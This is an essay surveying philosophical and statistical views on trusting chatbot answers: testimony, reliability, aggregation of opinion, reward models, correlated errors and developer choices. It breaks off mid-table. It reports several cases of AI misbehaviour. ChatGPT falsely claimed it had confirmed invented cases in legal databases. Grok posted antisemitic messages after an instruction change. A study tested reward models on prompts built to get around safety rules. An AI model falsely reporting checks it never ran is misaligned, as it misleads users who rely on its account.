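The philosopher Miranda Fricker, drawing on Edward Craig, distinguishes informants from sources of information. A colleague's wet umbrella is a source from which you can infer that it is raining. If she tells you that it is raining, she is an informant. *The Inconsistency Critique* (Petruzella, 2025) applies the distinction to AI. We check a thermometer only for accuracy, but with an informant we also consider sincerity, challenge claims and treat a retraction as meaningful. Petruzella observes that people usually treat chatbots as informants, arguing with them, accepting their corrections and getting annoyed when they are evasive. The chatbots' conversational design encourages this.

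Treating a chatbot as an informant can be a costly mistake. In 2023 a judge fined two lawyers who had cited court cases that ChatGPT had invented. The philosopher P. D. Magnus recounts in *On trusting chatbots* (2025) that one of them had asked ChatGPT whether the cases were real. It replied that it had confirmed they were in legal databases, which it had no way to consult. An honest colleague's assurance would have been good evidence, but ChatGPT's came from the same process that had invented the cases, so it needed checking as much as they did.

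But unlike a thermometer, a chatbot produces statements that a person can simply believe. In *AI-Testimony, Conversational AIs, and Our Anthropocentric Theory of Testimony*, Freiman (2024) explains why most philosophers don't count these statements as testimony. They assume that someone who testifies intends to tell us something, can be held responsible for its truth, and can betray our trust. The philosopher Elizabeth Fricker calls recorded announcements at railway stations "fake testimony", but accepts that they give passengers a good basis for belief.

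Freiman proposes a separate category, AI-testimony, with three conditions. The output has to state or imply a claim, an AI system has to generate and deliver it without direct human involvement, and receiving it has to feel like hearing or reading a person's words. A recorded train announcement fails the second condition because a person composed it, and so does a phone that reads out a text message from your brother. The people and institutions behind the system are responsible for AI-testimony, though Freiman leaves open how to divide that responsibility among them.

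This account describes well how people learn from chatbots, but it doesn't help them decide what to believe. A wrong boiling point can meet the same three conditions as a right one, and sounding human is no sign of accuracy. Bell (2026), in *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays*, suggests keeping the ordinary concept of testimony but using it only as a model, so that we reason about an AI system as if it were a human witness without claiming that it is one.

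Philosophers also disagree about whether an AI system can be an expert. In *Experts or Authorities?*, Ferrario and colleagues (2024) argue that it can't, because expertise requires understanding and intellectual abilities that these systems lack. They think that a person who has successfully made an AI system part of her own work can form a hybrid with it, which can be both an expert and an authority. In *AI, Experts, and Epistemic Authority*, Majszak and Sartori (2026) respond to another critic of comparing AI to experts. They say the comparison is meant only to show that AI can be a source of authority, and add that something can be both a scientific instrument and an expert.

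The reporting view doesn't require an AI to have the kind of expertise that involves understanding. If a chatbot gives the right drug dose more often than any other source a nurse has, she should use it whether or not it understands pharmacology. Understanding matters more when a patient has an unusual combination of illnesses, because the chatbot's record on ordinary cases is weak evidence of how accurate it will be on unusual ones.

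What the user should do depends on which comparison is right:

| If a chatbot is like | The user should check | After a wrong answer, the user should |
|---|---|---|
| An instrument | How it does in tests on such questions | Stop using it for them, or correct for the error |
| An authority | Whether it outperforms her on this subject | Defer less on this subject |
| An informant | Its competence and its honesty | Ask it to explain itself, and blame it if it lied |
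| A source of AI-testimony | Its test results and the conduct of the people behind it | Hold those people responsible |

Only the informant comparison requires the user to judge a chatbot's honesty, which she has no good way to do. The instrument comparison is the safest for a single answer, although a chatbot is an unusual instrument.

### The charge of indifference to truth

The best-known objection to the reporting view uses the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's account of bullshit. Frankfurt distinguishes a bullshitter, who doesn't care whether what he says is true, from a liar, who has to pay attention to the truth in order to hide it. *ChatGPT is bullshit* (Hicks, Humphries and Slater, 2024) argues that ChatGPT's output is bullshit in this sense, because the program can't care about truth and its designers built it to produce text that looks like a true statement. The paper also objects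 to calling ChatGPT's false statements "hallucinations", because the word affects how policymakers and the public understand the technology. The word suggests that a system that normally perceives the world has malfunctioned, whereas on the paper's account ChatGPT produces true and false statements in the same way.

*ChatGPT is bullshit* (2024) distinguishes hard bullshit, which is meant to mislead people about what the speaker is up to, from soft bullshit, which requires only indifference to truth. Both the paper and its published *Correction* (2024) say it is uncertain whether chatbots have intentions, so soft bullshit is the safer charge.

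Magnus explains this indifference by imagining a language model trained on everything people have written about chess, including records of games, commentary and gossip. It might play fairly well, but it would sometimes make an illegal move or tell a story about Bobby Fischer instead of moving. Unlike a chess program, which represents the board and the rules, this model represents talk about chess. In Magnus's view, telling a chatbot to answer truthfully doesn't help, because "truthfully" is just another word in the prompt.

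Magnus considers as a counterexample a model that Kenneth Li and colleagues trained only on written moves from the board game Othello. They found strong evidence that it had developed an internal representation of the board. Magnus replies that a chatbot's training text also includes the history of the game and essays on Shakespeare's play, any of which could affect its next move, so whatever model of the board it has is part of a model of language. This reply shows that the chatbot's representation of the board may sometimes fail, but not that it is missing. Experiments are needed to determine how far language models track truth internally.

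Even if the charge is correct and chatbots are indifferent to truth, that doesn't determine how reliable their answers are. Frankfurt himself wrote that bullshit "need not be false", a remark quoted in *ChatGPT is bullshit*, a post on the linguistics blog Language Log. A thermometer is also indifferent to truth, but its reading is tied to the temperature because heat makes the liquid inside expand. A chatbot's answer about ethanol's boiling point is tied to the facts too, though through more steps. Chemists measured the boiling point, they and others wrote it down, and training made that number the likely continuation.

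However, a system that is indifferent to truth lacks a safeguard. A chemist who cares about being right will tell you when she doesn't know a compound, but a system that only predicts text can answer just as fluently with a number for a compound its training text never mentioned. So the reply shows that a truth-indifferent system can be reliable, but testing is the only way to find out whether a particular system is.

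The reply is stronger for systems that do more than predict text. With web search, a chatbot can take the boiling point from a chemistry database and link to the entry. Magnus objected that quoting and citing require an ordinary database search, which a text predictor doesn't perform. A system that runs the search meets that objection, although it can still choose an unreliable page or misreport what a page says. If it writes and runs a program to convert 78 °C to Fahrenheit, the result no longer depends on which number is most common in the training text, though the program could still use the wrong formula.

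Checking makes the producer's attitude matter least. Suppose a model writes candidate proofs of which only a share *p* are valid, and a checker accepts all the valid ones but also a share *f* of the invalid ones. Among the accepted proofs, the share that are valid is

*p* / (*p* + (1 − *p*) × *f*)

If 5% of the model's proofs are valid (*p* = 0.05) and the checker accepts 0.1% of the invalid ones (*f* = 0.001), about 98% of the accepted proofs are valid. If the checker is a careless reader who accepts 30% of the invalid proofs, only about 15% of the accepted proofs are valid. The result depends on the quality of the check, even if the model is as indifferent to truth as Hicks and colleagues think. A user still has to make sure the proof is of the statement she cares about.

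*Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence* (Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc, 2025) argues that search and other tools make a language model "more convincing rather than more knowing". It describes the model as taking a random walk through possible words, in which nothing internal separates a true continuation from a false one. This concern is justified when an answer cites a page that doesn't support it, since the citation makes people less likely to check. But the paper also accepts that outside mechanisms can constrain a model's output to fit the facts. A database lookup or a proof checker can do this, and it can help a user get the right answer even if the system knows nothing.

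Tools are less helpful for questions about the minimum wage. A search can find the studies and a program can average their estimates, but no available check can show which studies made a fair comparison. When a chatbot answers whether abortion should be legal, it can check the figures it cites but not its conclusion.

### No single figure for reliability

Magnus has another objection that would hold even if chatbots cared about truth. A reliabilist needs to know how often a process gets things right, and Magnus argues that no such figure makes sense for chatbots. Accuracy differs from one chatbot to another, so a good result for ChatGPT is no evidence of how accurate Gemini is. It also changes as companies update their systems, sometimes between one conversation and the next. If a chatbot stops giving a notorious wrong answer, it may have improved in general, or someone may have fixed just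 that answer. Accuracy also depends on the topic, the wording and what came earlier in the conversation.

His example is the James–Rudner–Douglas thesis, a name that only a handful of papers use for a claim related to the argument from inductive risk. When he asked ChatGPT about the thesis at the start of a conversation, it said it had no information. When he asked about inductive risk first, it could answer that question pretty well, but it then wrote several paragraphs about the thesis that were often terrible. One answer said the thesis was named after William James, Karl Popper and C. I. Lewis, although Popper and Lewis aren't in the name. He was using a 2023 version of ChatGPT, so these exchanges don't show how often current systems make such mistakes. They do show how a good answer on one topic can mislead a user about the next, even when the two are closely related.

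Reliabilists have long faced a general form of this difficulty, called the generality problem. Every belief comes from a process that we can describe in many ways, and the success rate may depend on the description. For example, the same answer about ethanol comes from a chatbot, from this version answering chemistry questions, and from this version answering a chemistry question after a long conversation about cocktails. Reliabilism has no rule for choosing which of these rates determines whether the belief is justified.

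A natural reply is that chatbots can be validated one domain at a time. No single figure describes thermometers either. A fever thermometer is useless in an oven, but that doesn't cast doubt on its readings between about 35 and 42 °C. If a hospital tests one fixed version of a chatbot on questions about drug doses, worded as its nurses word them, good results are a sound reason to rely on that version for those questions.

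Testing a chatbot's accuracy is difficult because it takes so many questions. A chatbot with a true error rate of 1% has about a 5% chance of answering 300 independent questions correctly, because 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05. So a tester who wants to be fairly sure that the error rate is below 1% needs about 300 questions without a mistake. Doing this for each of 20 subjects and five typical ways of asking takes 30,000 questions, and the tests have to be repeated for each new version. A company can manage this where a computer can mark the answers. It is much harder where an expert has to read each one, and impossible where experts don't agree on the right answer, as with the effect of the next minimum wage rise.

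Domain testing therefore answers Magnus only in part. It works when the version is stable, the task is well defined, and someone can mark the answers. Outside such tasks, a user usually can't tell when she has left the tested area, because a chatbot doesn't show where that area ends. She can ask the same question in several ways. If the answers conflict, at least one is wrong, but answers that agree may all share the same mistake.

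### Who answers for the result

In science, reliability may not be enough, because researchers also have to vouch for their results. Koskinen starts from the widely accepted view that no member of a large research team can check everything, so each depends on colleagues' honesty and care as well as their skill. Peer review and record-keeping reduce the need for trust, but they also depend on people doing them honestly. Scientists can use an instrument they don't understand, as long as someone they trust understands it and takes responsibility for it. She argues that no one, including the developers, can fill that role for opaque AI.

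She gives the example of a colourful printed patch that Tom Brown and colleagues designed. When they placed it in a scene, image classifiers labelled the picture a toaster, whatever else was in it, and it isn't entirely clear why. A scientist would probably notice if a classifier called a seagull a toaster, but might well miss a subtler mistake.

Koskinen also worries about choices that involve values. Suppose an economist has a chatbot sort 10,000 survey answers by whether people lost their jobs because of a minimum wage rise. Many answers will be borderline, and how to sort them depends partly on which mistake would be worse. A human assistant could explain and defend her choices, but nobody can explain the chatbot's, so the economist can't take informed responsibility for them. Koskinen accepts that computational reliabilism describes well how scientists use opaque systems, but objects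 that it leaves out responsibility and doesn't distinguish trust from reliance.

In *Science Based on Artificial Intelligence Need not Pose a Social Epistemological Problem*, Peters (2024) replies that taking responsibility for a system requires the ability to design, monitor and control it, but not a full understanding of it. For example, parents are responsible for the damage a three-year-old does, even though they don't fully understand why the child does it. Koskinen answers that moral and legal responsibility differ from the informed kind that science needs. She seems right about this example, since a parent who pays for a broken window can't necessarily vouch for the child's account of how it broke.

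Peters argues, more convincingly, that human minds are opaque too. In *Living with Uncertainty*, Peters describes a neuroradiologist who diagnoses Alzheimer's disease from a brain scan. She can point to the plaques she saw, her training and her record of accurate diagnoses, but she can't list everything in her brain that led to the diagnosis. Researchers can offer similar evidence for an AI classifier, for example by masking the part of an image that seems to have mattered and checking whether the classification changes. Peters admits that no single method like this is foolproof, and suggests that the degree of trust should depend on how much uncertainty remains. These methods are easier to apply to a classifier with a fixed list of labels than to a chatbot's paragraph about the minimum wage.

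Ortmann (2025), in *Of Opaque Oracles*, argues from the example of AlphaFold 2 that scientists can rely on an opaque system that nobody fully understands. They need compelling tests of its reliability in the relevant context, carried out properly by trustworthy researchers. This is the best of the replies because it keeps people answerable for things they can know, such as how they tested the system and what they found. A parent similarly relies on the thermometer and trusts the people who tested it. For chatbots, the proposal works only where someone has tested the same version on the same kind of question, so Magnus's objection about variable reliability still applies.

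None of this matters when a chatbot only suggests an idea that people then test in other ways, and Koskinen agrees that such uses are not a problem. For example, an economist might ask a chatbot what else could explain a fall in employment. If it suggests a factory closure and she confirms the closure from payroll records, nobody has to vouch for the chatbot.

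## The view that AI answers aggregate what people think

In *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (2025), Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues compare language models to prices, government statistics, election results and library catalogues. All of these condense what many people know or want into something one person can use. The economist Friedrich Hayek described prices as summaries of far more detail than any buyer could follow. When a bad harvest raises the price of flour, for example, bakers use less of it, even if none of them has heard about the harvest.

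The paper calls models cultural technologies because, like print and internet search, they let people use information that others have created. It also calls them social technologies because they reorganise that information on a huge scale, as markets and bureaucracies do. On this account, someone who has a chatbot write a job application letter deals indirectly with thousands of earlier applicants, and with the workers who rated the chatbot's answers.

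Summaries of this kind leave out details that nobody can recover from the summary alone. Market prices, for example, may leave out the harm from carbon emissions. Before the 2008 financial crisis, central banks watched a few key variables and paid little attention to the housing market, where trouble was building.

In a 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Farrell and the statistician Cosma Shalizi ask what such summaries leave out and who gains from the omission. One of their examples is the 19th-century Chicago grain trade, where broad quality grades let people buy grain without inspecting it. But the owners of grain elevators could mix just enough good grain into a poor batch to sell it at the higher grade, at the expense of the farmers they had bought from. A chatbot's paragraph on the minimum wage could similarly mislead if it gave the average effect on all workers but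 not the separate effect on teenagers.

The essay also points out that a model trained to do well on average does worse on rare cases, and may give no sign that a case is rare. So the aggregation view predicts that a chatbot will be more accurate about ethanol than about a solvent that only three papers mention.

AI answers can still be reliable on this view. *The Epistemological Consequences of Large Language Models* (Hila, 2024) argues that models can reliably pass on information that people have already justified, although the models have no justification of their own. The boiling point of ethanol is an example. Cases where people disagree are harder, because it then matters exactly how a model combines their views.

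### A weighted mixture of authors

Shalizi (2025), in *On Feral Library Card Catalogs, or, Aware of All Internet Traditions*, explains that the first stage of training fits a model to the distribution of its training text. This follows from the penalty for each prediction, which is −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the text that came next. Suppose that 55% of the passages on minimum wage rises continue with "they reduce employment" and 45% with "they don't". A model that gives the first continuation a probability of 0.55 has an average penalty of about 0.69. If it gave 0.99 instead, the average would be about 2.08, because the penalty would be large on the 45% of passages that disagree. The average penalty is lowest at 0.55, whether or not minimum wage rises reduce employment.

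The 55% comes from many authors, and we can sort them into groups:

P(answer | question) = Σ *w*ᵍ × Pᵍ(answer | question)

Here *w*ᵍ is the share of the text on this question that group *g* wrote, and Pᵍ is how often that group gives the answer. With invented numbers, the sum might look like this:

| Group | Share of the text | How often it says "they cost jobs" | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
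| Economists | 10% | 30% | 3% |
| Journalists | 40% | 50% | 20% |
| Campaigners and lobbyists | 50% | 64% | 32% |
| Total | 100% | | 55% |

The weights depend on how much each group wrote, not on how many people are in it or how much they know. An opinion poll, by contrast, tries to count each person once. In this example, most economists think the rises don't cause job losses, but they write too little to decide the outcome.

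The wording of a question can change the weights. Shalizi describes prompting as conditioning, because the model estimates what text would follow the prompt. Suppose the user's question contains the word "elasticity", which appears in 30% of the economists' passages and 1% of everyone else's. Multiplying each group's share by how often it uses the word, then rescaling to add up to 100%, raises the economists' weight from 10% to about 77%. If the word is otherwise unrelated to the answer, the probability of "they cost jobs" falls from 55% to about 36%. Two users who ask the same question in different words can therefore get opposite answers without asking for a particular group's opinion.

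The formula is exact for the training text, since it only sorts passages by author, but it is an approximation for a model. To answer questions that nobody has asked before, a model has to treat similar contexts alike, which blurs some distinctions between authors. Post-training changes the probabilities further. Shalizi acknowledges that human-feedback training aims at a different distribution from that of the original text.

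### How a narrow majority can look unanimous

If a chatbot picks between the two answers in proportion to their probabilities, about 55 users in 100 will read that minimum wage rises cost jobs, and 45 will read that they don't. If it always picks the most likely answer, all 100 will read that the rises cost jobs. This is like an election in which a candidate with 55% of the vote wins the seat, except that voters can look up how close the result was and a chatbot's users normally can't.

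Developers can also choose something in between with a setting called temperature, which raises each probability to the power 1/*T* and rescales the results to add up to one. At *T* = 1 the split stays at 55 to 45. At *T* = 0.5 it becomes 60 to 40, and at *T* = 0.1 it is 88 to 12. As *T* approaches zero, so does the probability of the minority answer.

Chatbots don't always hide disagreement. If most authors who discuss the minimum wage mention that economists disagree, the most likely paragraph will mention it too. The problem is worst when a user asks for a one-word answer, or when each side writes as if the other didn't exist. Asking the chatbot ten times won't help if it always gives the most likely answer, because the user will get ten identical replies and may think the answer is certain.

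### One score for divided raters

Human-feedback training combines people's opinions in another way. The model that learns to predict raters' preferences, called a reward model, gives every answer a single score *u*. The usual formula turns two scores into the probability that a rater prefers answer *a* to answer *b*:

P(*a* preferred to *b*) = e^*u*(*a*) / (e^*u*(*a*) + e^*u*(*b*))

Equal scores give 50%, and a gap of 1.39 gives 80%. The formula doesn't include who the rater is. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, call this missing information "hidden context" and show what happens when it affects the ratings.

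Their example is a chatbot that helps American students apply to college. Its users compare answers that mention the Pell Grant, which helps low-income students pay for college, with answers that don't. Suppose 80% of the users are well off and would rather not read about the grant, while the other 20% need it. The answer without the grant wins 80% of comparisons, so it gets the higher score, and training pushes the chatbot to leave the grant out. Now suppose that reading about the grant lowers a well-off student's benefit by 1 point and raises a poorer student's by 10. Mentioning the grant would then be better on average, by 0.8 × (−1) + 0.2 × 10 = 1.2 points. The comparisons can't show this, because they record which answer each student prefers but not by how much.

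With more than two answers, the outcome can differ even from what the majority wants. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that the fitted scores rank answers by their Borda count, a measure from voting theory. An answer's Borda count is the average probability that a rater prefers it to each of the others. The proof assumes unlimited data and that every pair of answers is equally likely to be compared.

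Suppose 100 raters rank three replies to the minimum wage question: a one-line estimate, a balanced paragraph and a long essay. Fifty-five raters rank the estimate first, the paragraph second and the essay third. The other 45 rank the paragraph first, the essay second and the estimate third.

| Reply | Share of raters who prefer it to each of the others | Borda count |
|---|---|---|
| One line | 55% over the paragraph, 55% over the essay | 55% |
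| Paragraph | 45% over the line, 100% over the essay | 72.5% |
| Essay | 45% over the line, 0% over the paragraph | 22.5% |

The paragraph gets the highest score, although a majority prefers the single line to either alternative. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) treats this as a known failure of the Borda count. The result isn't obviously bad here, since nobody likes the paragraph least. But if the company had left out the essay, the line would have beaten the paragraph by 55 to 45, so whoever chooses which answers to compare can affect which one wins.

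Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that raters can also gain by misreporting their preferences. If the 55 who like the single line pretend to prefer the essay to the paragraph, the paragraph's count drops to 45% and the essay's rises to 50%. The line then wins with its original 55%.

These results don't make every reward model unfair. If raters differ only through random noise that affects all answers alike, the scores rank answers by their average benefit. Siththaranjan and colleagues also warn that giving more weight to strong preferences could be dangerous, since it would favour people with the most extreme ones.

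The problem also appears in real ratings. Siththaranjan and colleagues used a dataset in which raters had judged some answers for helpfulness and others for harmlessness. They tested reward models on prompts designed to get around a chatbot's safety rules. A model trained on both sets of ratings preferred the harmful answer 25% of the time, compared with 4% for a model trained only on the harmlessness ratings. The figure for the combined ratings fell to 13% when they estimated a range of scores for each answer and judged the answer by the low end of that range.

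For *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected 25 human ratings for each of many answers to open-ended requests. Reward models matched the average human rating less closely on answers that people disagreed about. So when people disagree, a reward model's single score is harder to justify and is also a less accurate estimate of their average rating.

### When a majority deserves trust

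In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, worked out when a majority is more reliable than its members. His jury theorem concerns an odd number of voters who choose between two answers, one of which is correct. Each voter is right with the same probability *p*, independently of the others. If *p* is above one half, the majority is more likely to be right than a single voter, and its accuracy approaches 100% as the group grows. If *p* is below one half, its accuracy approaches zero.

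For eleven voters, the majority is right when at least six of them are:

P(majority right) = Σ (from *k* = 6 to 11) C(11, *k*) × *p*ᵏ × (1 − *p*)¹¹⁻ᵏ

If eleven people vote independently and each is right 60% of the time, the majority is right about 75% of the time. With 101 such voters, that rises to about 98%. But if each voter is right only 40% of the time, a majority of eleven is right about 25% of the time, and a majority of 101 only about 2%. So a large body of text helps an AI on questions that most authors get right, but hurts it on questions where a misconception is popular.

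The theorem can justify a confident answer even when opinion is narrowly split. Suppose 100 independent authors, each right 60% of the time, divide 55 to 45 between two answers that seemed equally likely beforehand. The majority's ten-vote lead multiplies the odds in its favor by (0.6/0.4)¹⁰, or about 58, so its answer is about 98% likely to be right. Under these conditions, a chatbot that always picked the most likely answer would serve its users well.

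Authors are rarely independent, however. If six of the eleven voters copy their answer from one report, their shared answer always wins, and the majority is right only 60% of the time. Thousands of articles about the minimum wage may likewise rest on a handful of studies, yet each article still adds to the weight in the mixture. Copying does less harm for the boiling point of ethanol, because chemists can and do measure it separately.

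A formula for effective votes shows how much is lost. If *N* voters' errors have an average correlation of *ρ*, where 0 means that they are unrelated and 1 that they always occur together, the group is worth about

*N* / (1 + (*N* − 1) × *ρ*)

independent voters. *Model Capability Dominates* (2026) applies this to asking one model the same mathematics problem repeatedly. With a correlation of 0.3, eight attempts count as only 2.6. The paper found that telling the model to use a different strategy on each attempt wasn't the remedy it seemed to be. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026), which draws on votes from 28 language models, reaches a similar conclusion about large groups. When members share errors, even a very large committee keeps making some mistakes.

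Chatbots could make authors less independent over time. Hila worries that people who accept reliable AI answers will stop working out the reasons for themselves. If they then publish what the chatbot told them, they add more text but no new evidence.

The theorem does not help with whether abortion should be legal, because it applies only to questions that have a correct answer. A majority view on abortion shows a user what most authors favour.

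### Asking several chatbots

People who doubt one chatbot often ask another. Suppose a user thinks a claim is as likely to be true as false, and asks two chatbots that are each right about 90% of such claims. The value of their agreement depends on how often they make the same mistakes. This table compares independent errors with a case where the second chatbot is wrong on 60% of the questions that the first gets wrong:

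| Out of 1,000 questions | Independent errors | Shared errors |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 810 | 860 |
| They disagree | 180 | 80 |
| Both wrong | 10 | 60 |
| Chance that they are right when they agree | 98.8% | 93.5% |

The user could be 90% confident in one chatbot's answer, so when the chatbots share errors, the second one's agreement adds only 3.5 percentage points. The second chatbot is more useful for showing which answers may be wrong. The first makes 100 mistakes, and the second disagrees with it on 40 of them. When they disagree, each is right half the time, so the user needs other evidence to choose between them.

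Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula that connects this example to measured correlations. If the two error rates are *p*₁ and *p*₂, then

P(both wrong) = *p*₁*p*₂ + *ρ* × √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) × *p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

The shared-error case in the table corresponds to a correlation of about 0.56. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) found lower average correlations among 15 models that were current in mid-2026, at 0.46 on a mixed set of questions and 0.38 on a harder set. With those correlations, a reader could be 94% to 95% confident in an answer that two 90% accurate chatbots agreed on, which is still much closer to the shared-error case than to independence.

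Agreement is better evidence when there are many possible wrong answers, because two mistaken chatbots may give different ones. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often models give the same wrong answer, using 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions from one leaderboard and 349 models on 12,032 questions from another. When two models on the first leaderboard were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong options at random. On the second, where most questions had ten options, the figures were 42% and 13%. If the two chatbots in the table also gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time when both were wrong, the answers they agreed on would be right about 96% of the time.

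Kim and colleagues found that models from the same company or with the same architecture made more similar mistakes, as did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. Some of this may reflect the questions, since a tempting wrong option can attract good models just as it attracts good students, but the user is misled either way. Kim and colleagues also had models mark one another's answers, as people do when they paste one chatbot's reply into another to check it. A model used as a marker overstated the accuracy of weaker models because it accepted the mistakes it shared with them.

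Later studies found much the same with larger groups. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven families judge whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. The label chosen by most of 100 human annotators counted as correct. On the main set of 1,000 items, the nine models were equivalent to about 2.2 independent votes. Their majority was right 72% of the time, whereas independent models with the same error patterns would have been right about 94% of the time. When all nine agreed, they were right 91% of the time. The human annotators also shared errors, but less, with comparable figures of 4.0 to 5.8 votes across three datasets.

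A majority vote among models can also be less accurate than the best single model. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), 15 models voting together answered 84.3% of the questions correctly, while the best single model answered 90.5% correctly. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but the vote couldn't identify which one. The models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. Chen tested 67 models from 21 providers on open-ended mathematics and found that all of them failed on 5.2% of the problems. That is only 17 problems, but no voting rule could have produced a correct answer to any of them.

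Choosing chatbots from different companies protects against shared errors less than one might expect. Gorbett and colleagues studied 15 models with downloadable weights, reading their judgements from their internal activity. With one method of reading them, two models from different families both accepted a false claim 8.9% of the time, compared with 9.8% for two from the same family. With another method, pairs from different families did slightly worse than pairs from the same family. Each model's accuracy mattered at least as much as whether the models' errors were related.

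The same study suggests a check that needs no answer key. A user can ask both chatbots whether 61 is smaller than 72, and then, in a new conversation, whether 61 is larger than 72. A chatbot that says yes both times must be wrong once. But if both chatbots say no to the first question and yes to the second, their answers are consistent and the check won't reveal the error.

Combining models can still be useful. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) reports that choosing the answer most models agree on can work better than having a specially trained model score the reasoning. Its analysis predicts that this depends on the models making different errors. *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (Douven, 2026) describes a forecasting test by Schoenegger and colleagues in which the median forecast of 12 models was statistically indistinguishable from that of 925 people. The test had only 31 questions, so it could have missed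 a moderate difference. Still, it is evidence that combining forecasts from a dozen models can be useful on questions where nobody could have copied the answer.

### How alike the answers are

For requests with no correct answer, the concern is that every chatbot will offer the same few ideas. Jiang and colleagues gave 100 open-ended requests to 25 models and collected 50 responses to each request from each model. They measured similarity with software that turns each text into a list of numbers and compares the lists, where 100% is a complete match. Responses from different models were on average 71% to 82% similar. When asked for a metaphor about time, the models mostly wrote that time is a river, and a smaller group of responses called it a weaver.

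*How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) argues that this study's baseline is weak. As a reference point, Jiang and colleagues gave the similarity between responses to unrelated requests, which is usually 10% to 20%. But any two sensible answers to the same request will share a topic and much of their vocabulary. Schaeffer and colleagues found that between a fifth and a third of response pairs with different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief, scored above 80%. In the original study, 61% of pairs did, so the effect is real but smaller than it first appeared.

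It is less clear whether models are more alike than people are. The river has been a favourite metaphor for time since Heraclitus, so a faithful summary of human writing would include it often. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers for comparison but suspected that language models had written most of them. Kim and colleagues cite some evidence from Emily Wenger and Yoed Kenett, who found that models' responses to creative tasks resembled one another much more than people's did.

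About 80% of responses from the newer models that Schaeffer and colleagues tested included the river. This is consistent with the models favouring the most common answer, but they could still produce rarer ideas. When the models were asked for something less predictable, the most common idea's share of classifiable responses across twelve topics fell from 48% to about 35%. Someone who wants to know what a minority thinks about the minimum wage may therefore do better to ask for that view directly than to ask a second chatbot the same question.

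### Whether a summary can produce new results

Critics of the aggregation view object that a summary can contain only what people have put into it, but AI systems have produced new results, including proofs that mathematicians had tried and failed to find. The same objection applies to simple arithmetic. If a user asks for the product of two eight-digit numbers that nobody has ever multiplied, the model has no written answer to summarise.

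Defenders can reply that a summary often contains more than any contributor knew, just as a market price reflects more than any one trader knows. Farrell and colleagues suggest that models could find patterns across human culture that no one person could see. Suppose one paper reports that a drug blocks an enzyme, and another that the enzyme causes a disease. If nobody has read both, a system that combines them can suggest a treatment that is new to everyone. But in 2025 Shalizi wrote that, although markets and scientific disciplines achieve things beyond any individual mind, he had no idea what such feats would be for large models. The new proofs are an obvious candidate for such a feat.

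This reply works for new combinations of old findings. To cover the multiplication, defenders have to read Pᵍ as what a group *would* write if asked, which includes the correct product if the group can multiply. That is reasonable, since predicting a careful person's arithmetic requires some way of doing arithmetic. But the further defenders take this reading, the less the view rules out. If it includes whatever mathematicians would write after another ten years of work, almost any correct proof counts as a summary of what people think, and the aggregation view no longer differs much from the reporting view.

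The view is more convincing when its scope is limited. Farrell and Shalizi's essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute focuses on language models and sets aside scientific uses such as predicting how proteins fold. Shalizi also notes that developers can train a model toward a distribution other than that of its training text. When a model is rewarded for attempts that pass a proof checker, the result contains information that no author supplied, and the mixture formula no longer describes it well. No such checker exists for whether abortion should be legal, so an answer to that question still depends on whose writing and whose ratings went into it.

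## The view that makers' choices shape every answer, and attempts at neutrality

If an AI's answer about abortion depends on whose writing and ratings went into it, someone had to choose the writers and raters. The standpoint view starts from those choices. It draws on Sandra Harding and Donna Haraway, who hold that people always gather knowledge from some position in the world. A researcher's position affects which questions seem worth asking and which assumptions seem too obvious to test.

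Neither philosopher concludes that all accounts are equally good. Harding uses "weak objectivity" for research that claims to be neutral without examining the researcher's own assumptions. "Strong objectivity" requires researchers to examine their position as critically as their evidence, and to start from the lives of people whom research has usually left out. Suppose economists count jobs before and after a minimum wage rise and find no change. Someone who starts from the lives of shift workers may ask whether employers cut hours instead, since a worker whose week fell from 35 hours to 20 still counts as employed. Anyone can use payroll records to check the answer, even though the question came from a particular position.

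Researchers who state their position tell others where to look for mistakes. A chatbot's maker can do the same by publishing who rated its answers and what instructions the raters followed.

### The choices a developer makes

A developer decides which text to train on, who rates the answers, what the written rules require and which requests the model refuses. Susienka argues in *Bearing the Moral Weight* that the distance between those who make these decisions and those who read the output creates an illusion of objectivity. She adds that more data won't necessarily remove a widespread bias.

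A slant in refusals is easy to overlook because each refusal can seem neutral. If a chatbot declines to write a joke about one party's leader but writes one about the other's, neither reply shows a slant on its own.

In February 2024, Google's Gemini drew a racially diverse group when users asked for German soldiers in 1943 uniforms, and it refused to draw white men. Susienka explains that Google had added hidden prompts asking for diversity, to avoid the stereotyped images that earlier generators produced. Without those prompts, a request for scientists would probably have returned white men, because the best-known images of scientists show white men. So Google couldn't have avoided a choice by leaving the model alone. The diverse picture of soldiers was an error because photographs show what German soldiers looked like in 1943, but photographs can't settle what an unnamed scientist should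 look like.

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, has had similar trouble with the instructions for its chatbot Grok. In May 2025 Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions. xAI blamed an unauthorised change to the system prompt and began publishing its prompts. That July it added an instruction not to shy away from politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated, and deleted it within days, after Grok had posted antisemitic messages.

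The aggregation view can't explain such changes, because neither public opinion nor the training text changed when Grok's replies did. Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, measured how far instructions alone can move a model. They had 7,434 Americans state their positions on contested issues and rate AI answers on a scale from 0 (strong disapproval) to 1 (strong approval). One model, OpenAI's GPT-5.4, wrote answers under four kinds of instruction:

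| Instruction | Approval on the conservative side | Approval on the liberal side |
|---|---|---|
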